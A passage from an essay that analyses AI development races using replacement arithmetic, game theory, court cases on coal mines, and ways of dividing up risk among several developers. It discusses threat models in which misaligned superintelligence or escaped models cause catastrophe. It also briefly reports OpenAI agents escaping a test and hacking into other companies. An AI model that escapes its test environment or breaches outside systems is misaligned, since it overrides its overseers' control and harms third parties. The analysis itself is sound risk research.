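| Risk from the developer's own system | 10% | above 12% |
| Rivals' risk once hurried | 22% | above about 22.9% |
| Rivals' risk if nobody hurries them | 20% | below about 19.4% |

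Nobody can estimate any of these numbers that precisely, so a developer who believed the figures in the middle column could honestly say only that its entry makes little difference in expectation and might do harm. The developer's estimate of its own risk needs the most careful checking, because the developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic. If it estimates that risk at 10% and the true figure is 13%, it should not have entered.

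The case for entering is much stronger for a developer that is far safer than its rivals and likely to win. With a 50% chance of being first and a risk of 5%, the total risk with entry is 13.5%, and entry helps as long as the replacement probability is above 67.5%. That developer could greatly overestimate the replacement probability and still be right to enter.

Small changes in wording can also change the answer a lot. If "coming regardless" literally means that replacement is certain, the risk without entry is 20%, and the gain from entry rises from 0.6 points to 1.6. Or suppose the rivals' 20% is an average, with a 60% chance that the replacement is a fairly careful company with a 12% risk and a 40% chance that it is a careless one with a 32% risk. A developer that compares itself only with the careless company calculates a risk without entry of 30.4% and a gain of 12 points, twenty times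 the correct 0.6.

Anthropic would make this mistake if it compared itself with an authoritarian state, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind would take its place first.

### What the example leaves out

We assumed that only the first system matters. If rivals build their own systems a few months later, finishing first helps only if the winner can use its lead to make the later systems safer. We also assumed that the developer's own risk stays at 10% while it races, although a company trying to finish first may cut the same corners as its rivals.

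The example ignores delay too. Suppose that abstaining would slow the whole field, and that each month of delay lets people lower the rivals' risk by a tenth of a point. A delay of a little over six months would then cancel the 0.6-point gain. On the same assumption, two weeks would be worth about 0.05 points, or about four million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. So even if Hinton's estimate is right, it doesn't follow that his contribution was harmless. (It doesn't follow that it was harmful either, because the sum leaves out everyone whom AI might cure two weeks sooner.)

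Finally, we treated all catastrophes as equally bad and gave no value to the benefits of AI. If the system would do a lot of good, the 5% chance that nobody builds it is partly a loss, and entry looks better than it does from the risk figures alone.

### Entering and staying

Anthropic entered the race years ago, so its decision now is whether to stay, and the numbers may differ. In the example, the newcomer hurried its rivals, which raised their risk from 20% to 22%. They might not slow down if it left. In that case, the risk without it would be 0.95 × 22%, or 20.9%, and staying would lower the risk by 2.5 points instead of 0.6. It is uncomfortable that the damage done by the developer's own arrival gives it a stronger reason to stay, but the reasoning is correct, since leaving can't undo that damage. However, this reasoning can't justify the original decision to enter, and a company that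 uses it should admit how much its entry raised the rivals' risk.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation needed. Lawfare quotes the statement and agrees that one company would accomplish little by pausing. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The small gaps between the leading companies support Anthropic's prediction that someone else would soon take the lead. If it makes no difference who leads, Anthropic would lose only business by pausing. The positive case requires that it make a large difference, so to make that case Anthropic needs to show that the next company in line is more dangerous.

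*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is consistent with the arithmetic. If the developer's own system were as dangerous as its hurried rivals', at 22%, the total risk would be 22% if it stayed and 20.9% if it left, because staying would guarantee that somebody built the system without making it any safer.

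Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the pause. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Governments negotiating a slowdown would be trying to lower the replacement probability. Lifland could therefore accept that Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone and still reject "coming regardless" as a reason for governments not to try.

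### George the chemist

The same estimates apply to one person deciding whether to take a job. The best-known case is in *A critique of utilitarianism* by the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that the job will otherwise go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

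Williams stipulates all the facts that would otherwise have to be estimated. If George declines, another man will certainly take the job immediately and do more harm than George would. If George accepts, nobody else will work faster as a result. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, will therefore tell George to accept.

Real jobs are more complicated. Suppose the zealous chemist would advance the weapons by ten units a year and George by six. If the other man is certain to get the job should George refuse it, George prevents four units a year by accepting. If the laboratory might instead leave the post empty, the expected progress without George is lower, and once the chance of filling the post falls below 60%, George does harm in expectation by accepting. The benefit of accepting also depends on where the other chemist goes, since he may do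 the same zealous work at another weapons laboratory.

A popular job at an AI company has a high replacement probability because the company can choose from many good applicants. The gap between a new employee and the next candidate may be small for an ordinary engineer but large for someone with an unusual skill. Being easy to replace therefore strengthens the excuse that someone else would do the work, but weakens the positive case for taking the job.

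Williams didn't think that better arithmetic would solve George's problem. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of the essay, he considers two effects that a utilitarian might add in order to reach a more comfortable answer. George might feel terrible about the work, but if taking the job really is right, a utilitarian has to regard those feelings as irrational and can't give them much weight. Or other people might follow his example, but George isn't a public figure, and the people who might copy him have probably made up their minds. (Hinton was a public figure, and newspapers around the world reported his departure from Google. For someone like him, the effect of the example is a real part of the sum.)

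Williams's objection is that the calculation leaves out George's integrity. We ordinarily think each person is especially responsible for their own actions, rather than for other people's. Pomona College's notes on the essay, *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), explain that Williams blames utilitarians for holding people responsible for too much, including what other people do. If George refuses and the other chemist makes better weapons, a utilitarian counts the result against George, as though the two men differed only in how much they produced. But George has built part of his life around opposing this research. Telling him to put that opposition aside because somebody else is keen to do the work treats his deepest convictions as one more item in the total.

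The usual reply is that integrity can be self-indulgent. The people whom the better weapons would kill might not think George's integrity was worth their lives. Williams anticipates the charge of "squeamishness", and answers that it persuades only someone who already sees the matter as a utilitarian does. His answer seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't remove the harm to the victims. George's integrity doesn't change his marginal impact, but Williams argues that a decent person may have reasons to refuse other than impact. An AI researcher who thinks that building superintelligence is wrong can refuse a job for such reasons without showing that her refusal will slow anyone down.

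The objection also weakens the excuse that somebody else would have done Hinton's work. Even if that is true, Hinton did the work, and if we are especially responsible for our own acts, he can't pass that responsibility to a person who never had to act.

### What courts made of it

Mining companies often say that if one mine doesn't produce the coal, another will. Environmental Law Australia calls this the "drug dealers defence". Courts have had to decide how much evidence this argument needs.

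The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming covering about two billion tons of coal. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal, and burning their output would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The Bureau had to compare approving the leases with refusing them, and it concluded that refusal would make no real difference to national emissions because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

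A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*. Judge Briscoe (2017) wrote that the Bureau had no evidence that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons of coal a year, or do so at a similar price. The Bureau had said that the replacement coal would cost more. When coal costs more, power companies burn less of it and more of other fuels. A government forecast that the Bureau had relied on included a scenario in which coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 and Americans used 16% less of it. The court called the assumption that other mines would replace all of the coal "irrational", because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

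The State of Wyoming defended the argument on appeal by saying that the replacement would come from the same region and be just as cheap. The court rejected this because the Bureau had never said so and had pointed to mines outside the region.

Briscoe found only that the Bureau couldn't assume that refusing the leases would save no carbon, not that it would save any particular amount. The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of them.

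Two years later an Australian court heard both the excuse and the positive case from Gloucester Resources, which wanted to dig a new mine for coking coal, the kind used to make steel. The company's expert argued that if Australia didn't supply the coal, companies would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, so the emissions would happen anyway. He added that emissions might rise, because Australian mines work to some of the highest environmental standards in the world. This second argument is very close to Anthropic's argument that careful developers should not leave the frontier to careless ones.

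The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected both arguments. It found it was not certain that another country would open a new mine, since India was already taxing coal and developing countries might follow Australia's lead in refusing new mines. It dismissed the claim about standards because experts on both sides agreed that other existing or approved Australian mines could meet the demand.

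That last finding is a problem for the court's reasoning. If other Australian mines can supply the coal, steelmakers may burn nearly as much of it as before, and refusing this mine may save little carbon. The finding counters the concern that mining would move to dirtier places, but it supports the company's simpler claim that somebody else would sell the coal. To show how much carbon the refusal would save, someone would have had to estimate how far prices would rise and how much less coal steelmakers would then buy.

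The court also gave a reason that doesn't depend on substitution. It said that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because some hypothetical other project might cause the same one. As a claim about marginal impact this is wrong, because what others would do is part of the comparison. As a rule for a public authority it makes more sense, since an authority that accepts the excuse from one applicant has to accept it from all of them, and each can then point to the others. (The emissions weren't decisive in any case. The court said that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it.)

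These cases apply only partly to AI. Coal can be partly replaced: if other mines make up 80% of the lost 230 million tons, the country still burns 46 million tons less. But a single rival that builds a dangerous AI system may be enough to cause the whole catastrophe. Closing a mine also makes the remaining coal more expensive, whereas closing an AI company frees up researchers and chips that can help its rivals build faster. Near-perfect replacement is therefore a more reasonable guess for AI than it was for coal. A developer who relies on it should still provide evidence of who the replacement would be and how soon it would arrive, which the Bureau failed to do.

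## Predicting how rivals will respond

A coal mine that closes affects other mines mainly through the price of coal. AI companies watch each other much more closely. When one slows down, the others may slow down too or hurry to take its customers. An estimate of the effect that holds rivals' behavior fixed can even have the wrong sign.

Suppose three companies are each about to release a model. One considers three more months of testing, which would cut the risk of a serious accident with its own model from 4% to 2%. The other two models carry a risk of 3% each, so the total is now about 10%. (Adding risks this small gives nearly the right answer.)

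If the rivals carry on as planned, the extra testing lowers the total by two points. But they might see a chance to win customers and cut their own tests short, which raises their risks to 4.5% each. The total then rises to 11%, and the careful company has made the world more dangerous. Or customers might come to expect longer tests, so that both rivals also get down to 2%. The total then falls by four points, twice what the company expected. In general:

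*marginal impact = direct effect + effect through rivals' responses*

The direct effect here is minus two points, and the effect of the rivals' responses is plus three, zero or minus two. The company can estimate the direct effect from its own tests. To estimate the effect of the responses, it has to know what its rivals want and what they expect it to do.

### Two games

Suppose two developers choose at the same time whether to work carefully or rush. The numbers below show how much one developer values each outcome, and the rival's numbers are the same with the roles swapped.

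| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 1 |
| Developer is hasty | 3 | 2 |

If the rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and haste is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So care is better when *p* is above one half. Both developers would most like both to be careful, but if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to be careful, both will hurry and get 2 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma* or a *stag hunt*.

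If the 3 rises to 5, perhaps because a hasty developer with a careful rival would take the whole market, haste is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always one more than care. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both developers hurry however much they trust each other, and again each gets 2 instead of 4.

Changing that one number changes what it takes to get the developers to be careful. In a trust dilemma, convincing each developer that the other will be careful is enough. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer who is convinced of this will take advantage of it by rushing, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining developers who rush.

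Both calculations assume that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the developer's. That makes sense if they choose once and in secret, but AI companies see each other's products and react. Suppose the rival is 80% likely to be careful if the developer is careful, and 30% likely if the developer is hasty. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, care is then worth 1 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.4, and haste is worth 2 + 3 × 0.3, or 2.9. Care is the better choice whenever it raises the chance of a careful rival by more than about 33 percentage points. A promise to be careful for as long as the rival is careful can have this effect. A *unilateral commitment*, a promise to be careful whatever the rival does, gives a rival with these payoffs no reason to be careful, because the rival gets 5 from haste and only 4 from care.

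Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other for haste, which often keeps both careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines whether this would work for two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. Reaching AGI ends the game, so a country that hurries and wins is never punished. The study finds that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and when careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when both countries think AGI is close.

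### When speed costs safety

Real developers can choose any degree of care, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which they do. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so once a team has won, the risk depends only on that team's level of safety.

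A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it makes its own AI more dangerous in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

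*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its own safety, a situation that game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

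| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. The effect of more teams also shows the error in assuming that rivals won't react. Suppose a third team joins two that know nothing, with an enmity of 1. If it adopted their safety level of one half and they didn't react, the risk would stay at 50% and its entry would seem harmless. But in the three-team equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of only a third, so the risk rises to 67%.

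Information about capability also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today public test scores show roughly where everyone stands, and the leading companies are almost level, which is a dangerous combination in this model.

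These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that no team can stop or make an agreement. Adding teams can also lower the risk rather than raise it. If capability matters much more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the winner more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

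### Whether AI is a race

People who think restraint loses usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI might stay behind for good, and that any treaty would be unstable because countries would be tempted to break it. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if an enemy attacks. On Ash's view, building AGI amounts to firing it, and a country that held back would have no AGI to retaliate with. Ash concludes that the risk of catastrophe would stop nobody unless it were well above 50%.

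*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes both of them and answers with a calculation. Let winning be worth *W*, losing to a rival cost the same amount, and a catastrophe cost *D*, all compared with a world where nobody builds. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and holding back is worth nothing. Holding back is therefore better when

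*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a trust dilemma, in which a country still does better to build if its rival builds.

One reader objected that *W* might be as large as *D*, since a leader who wins might expect to escape ageing and live more or less forever. The threshold also applies only to a leader who is certain that the rival will hold back, and real leaders have to guess. A leader whose estimate of *q* is just above the threshold should hold back only if they strongly trust the rival to do the same. On the same assumptions, with catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts *q* at 12% should hold back only if the rival is at least 81% likely to do so.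 If the leader puts *q* at 20%, the figure falls to 44%.

Leaders also disagree about *q*. A leader who puts it at 2% will build regardless of what others do. A rival who puts it at 20% will build too if they know the first leader will. One confident sceptic is therefore enough to start the race, and changing that person's mind might do more good than any show of restraint.

Other critics of racing doubt that the first to build AGI would win anything. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, published by Time (2023), Grace (2023) points out that someone can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but the AI itself may win this one. Grace adds that the right move also depends on how much safety a slower pace buys and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities that are each hurrying to bring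 in a wooden horse, which may hold treasure or soldiers, before their enemies get one. A city that sees its neighbours hurrying learns what they believe about the horses but still doesn't know what is inside them.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that nobody gained a lasting advantage by winning a race to electricity or the motor car. Countries without stealth bombers had slightly worse planes, whereas those without nuclear weapons had nothing comparable. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it reached a threshold and then improved itself almost overnight, which is also when people would find it hardest to control. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology therefore has little reason to fear coming second, while anyone expecting an explosion should worry about what happens even if they come first. This argument leaves out a middle case,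 in which AI speeds up AI research over a year or two and could turn a lead of a few months into a large one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it military dominance, and argue that this makes racing more dangerous. A rival that expects permanent defeat could speed up, but it could also steal the model, or sabotage or bomb the data centres. Their example of a trust dilemma gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with nothing. With those numbers, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, which is why they say that treaty inspections needn't be perfect. The threshold is this low because the example values joint restraint so highly. If joint restraint were worth 3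 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

They also describe a case in which America should build superintelligence. America estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building is the smaller risk. A treaty that cut the 20% to 5% would make not building the smaller risk, so America would be wrong to treat the 20% as fixed.

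In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further and argue that racing is in no country's interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other country gets 0. They lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because the winner might not achieve lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

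This is true only in a narrow sense. On their revised numbers, racing and restraint are both worth 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. A country with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. Their conclusion needs a further assumption, and they offer two. Extinction might be so much worse than a rival's victory that the outcome where both race is worth less than 0, not 1. Or racing might provoke the rival to race. If China were 80% likely to hold back when America did, but 30% likely when America raced, restraint would be worth 2.4 to America and racing 1.6.

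Their argument therefore depends heavily on how China would respond. They cite a 2025 finding by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither public rhetoric nor evidence about investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. If that was right, America could still have avoided provoking a race, but it doesn't follow that it could have stopped one already under way.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the version of Anthropic's scaling policy that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for AI companies today. He says some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expects a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks the leader of a race can most credibly offer a draw.

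Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of a rival's pause, but they would prefer that everyone stopped. A company in third place might not prefer that, if it likes its chances in the race better than a freeze that leaves it third. Promises to match its restraint won't influence such a company, so a government would have to hold it back. Karnofsky's point about offering a draw is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify staying ahead indefinitely unless the company also said when it would make the offer.

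### What rivals have done

Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, so rivals' past behavior is often better evidence. Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had largely kept it from the public, partly to protect its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing such products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

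Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually, but ChatGPT made it hurry, which changed what Google did as well as how it talked. An estimate of OpenAI's impact that left out Google's reaction, as Altman's 2015 email did, would have missed one of OpenAI's largest effects.

The effect of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is harder to determine. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to R1.

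Other reactions are just as ambiguous. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. He did this about a month after R1 appeared, but Google was also competing with American rivals. The White House published an AI action plan that July with "Winning the Race" in its title, but President Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before the panic in the markets. R1 changed what people said, but none of these episodes shows that it made an American developer move faster than it otherwise would have.

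The releases of ChatGPT and R1 are evidence of how companies respond to a rival's speed. A company thinking of slowing down needs to know how rivals respond to restraint, and there are few cases to learn from. Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the rush that followed. But Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly until 2023, so the case is poor evidence of what a public, conditional offer to hold back would achieve.

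In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. OpenAI was responding to its own accident, not to a rival that had slowed down, so the episode doesn't show whether companies will slow down when others do.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter published that month, is a statement, though some of its signatories run the companies concerned. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post supporting it, notes that the letter doesn't call for a change of pace now. Signing it therefore didn't commit anyone to slowing down.

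The value of such a signature depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would sign a call for joint restraint and keep racing, since each gains if the others take the call seriously. In a trust dilemma, signing can change what companies do by making each more confident that the others would hold back. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this kind of reason when he wrote that the letter helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

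The companies' fear of slowing down alone is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma, which Axios assumed, and a trust dilemma, in which companies that distrust each other also refuse to slow down alone. To tell the two apart, we would have to see whether a company kept racing once it was sure that the others had stopped.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This is mildly encouraging, since these rivals could have mocked the proposal and presented themselves as the companies that would keep going. But Karnofsky's prediction was about a company that actually pauses, whereas Amodei had only asked for a slowdown,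 and his rivals gave up very little by agreeing.

Musk has backed a pause before. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

If a developer facing the trust dilemma in the table thought its rivals were 30% likely to be careful, it might reasonably have raised that estimate to 40% after the September statements. That is still below one half, so the developer should have kept racing. It could raise its estimate by much more if a rival cancelled a large training run or let outside inspectors count its chips, because the rival would be giving up something valuable.

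## Judging risks to which several developers contribute

A developer that has concluded its rivals will keep racing whatever it does can still ask how much danger its own work adds to theirs. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger thinks judging companies this way is too lenient. In *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from his newsletter The Real AI, he compares an AI company to a laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He says its work obviously doesn't become acceptable if its staff learn that another laboratory is equally careless.

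He is right, but judging by marginal risk leads to the same answer. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21% chance between them. The second adds about ten percentage points, almost as much as the first, so someone who looked only at marginal risk would want to close both. Other people's recklessness makes a contributor's marginal risk small only if the disaster would probably have happened without that contributor.

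Krueger originally treated AI in much the same way. There are three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so he put the marginal risk from each at a third to a tenth of the total. He doubted that dividing a risk of human extinction by three or ten would make it acceptable. A commenter showed that the marginal risk could be far smaller, and Krueger added a footnote conceding this.

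### Three developers and one superintelligence

The commenter imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Their chances are independent, so one developer's failure tells us nothing about the others. The first superintelligence decides what happens. It has a 90% chance of being *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and then everyone dies. Otherwise it protects the world from any that come later. With *n* developers:

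*total risk = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)*

Here 0.2ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail to build one.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Total risk | Added by the last to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds so little risk because there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two succeeds. Then the third can change only whose superintelligence comes first, and all three are equally dangerous. It adds to the risk only if both rivals fail, it succeeds and its system is misaligned, which has a probability of 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 2.88%. The catastrophe is largely *overdetermined*, meaning it would happen even if any one contributor had abstained.

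The result depends on the assumptions. If an aligned superintelligence couldn't protect anyone from a later misaligned one, the total would be 92.2% with two developers and 97.8% with three, so the third would add 5.6 points. If the third developer hurried the others, raising the chance of misalignment from 90% to 92%, the third would add 4.9 points. But if its own system had only a 50% chance of being misaligned, its entry would lower the total by about ten points, because it would sometimes finish ahead of a more dangerous rival.

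The table also matters to anyone negotiating a halt. If the developers stop one after another, the first to stop removes 2.88 percentage points of risk, the second 14.4 and the last 72. An agreement that only two of the three obey would remove less than a fifth of the risk. But Krueger points out that a developer facing risks like these has a selfish reason not to build alone, since few people would accept an 80% risk of extinction. That makes the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

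### Dividing up the total

Each of the three developers has a marginal impact of 2.88 points when measured from the present. Together these come to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of the total that nobody seems to have caused. These impacts therefore can't be used to divide responsibility among the developers, since the shares would have to add up to the total.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to calculate them in 1953. Imagine that the developers enter one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of entry. Three developers can enter in six orders, and each of them comes first in two, second in two and last in two. So the *Shapley value* of each is:

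*(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points*

The three Shapley values sum to 89.28, the whole risk. Each is a third of the total, so Krueger's original figure correctly gave each developer's share of the risk but not its marginal risk. In this example, a developer's Shapley value is also the chance that its system is the one that kills everyone.

Shares like these are useful for dividing a bill. If a government made the three developers pay for an emergency fund, it could charge them in proportion to their Shapley values. The method also works when developers contribute unequally. If one developer had only a 20% chance of building a superintelligence, its value would be 7.4 points and the other two developers' values would be 39.8 points each, so it would pay much less than they would.

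But the Shapley value doesn't predict what happens when one developer leaves. Much of each developer's 29.76 points comes from the orders in which it enters an empty field and adds 72 points, and the field is no longer empty. If one of the three leaves today, the risk falls by 2.88 points. The values of the remaining two rise from 29.76 to 43.2 points each, which absorbs nearly all of the departing developer's share. A company that claimed to have removed 29.76 points by quitting would be making the mistake Parfit found in crediting each rescuer with an equal share of the miners.

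### Separate accidents and shared flaws

Many AI risks are less like a single superintelligence and more like the careless laboratories. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the exact total is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the second model adds 0.99 points. In general, for independent accidents:

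*marginal risk = own risk × (1 − total risk from everyone else)*

If nine models each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, a tenth with the same risk still adds 0.91 percentage points to the total. When risks are this small, the danger from rivals gives a developer little excuse for adding its own. The excuse becomes strong only when the rivals are already very likely to cause the disaster.

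The combined risk from two models can also exceed the sum of their separate risks. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies and so become harder to control. They add that some harms grow with the number of users. If two companies' chatbots give dangerous medical advice, neither company can excuse itself by pointing to the other, because the chatbots mostly harm different people.

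Correlation has the opposite effect, because it reduces the risk that each additional model adds. Krueger acknowledges in a footnote that developers use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe, the others probably are too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a training method everyone uses has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw gives each model a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Each model alone carries a 1% risk, as before. But two together carry a risk of 2% × 75%, or 1.5%, so the second adds only half a percentage point. Ten models carry a risk of almost exactly 2%, and further models barely raise it.

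So correlation makes adding another developer less harmful. But it also raises the chance that both models fail from 0.01% to 0.5%, which matters if the world could recover from one disaster but not from two. It makes shared research more valuable too. A developer that quits removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, whereas one that finds and fixes the flaw for everybody removes all 1.5. A developer that relies on correlation to justify continuing therefore has a strong reason to publish what it learns about safety.

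Krueger also objects that a company can make the marginal risk of each release as small as it likes by moving at the same pace in smaller steps, while the total risk keeps rising as before. This objection applies even if the company calculates its marginal risk correctly. Parfit gave a similar warning about nuclear engineers who ignore one-in-a-million chances. If each component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, and the world's reactors contain 100,000 such components, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days is 63%.

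### Bandits and torturers

Philosophers have long discussed people who excuse a harm by dividing it into small parts. In an example by Glover, a hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they plan to do it again, but some now doubt that it is right. One bandit suggests that each of them take a single bean from every bowl, since each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody can notice the loss of one. They do this and leave believing that none of them has harmed anyone, although the villagers are as hungry as before.

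Glover responds to the bandit case with what he calls the *principle of divisibility*, which holds that where harm is a matter of degree, a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. If a hundred similar acts together make a noticeable difference, each causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit took a hundred beans, so each is responsible for taking one lunch.

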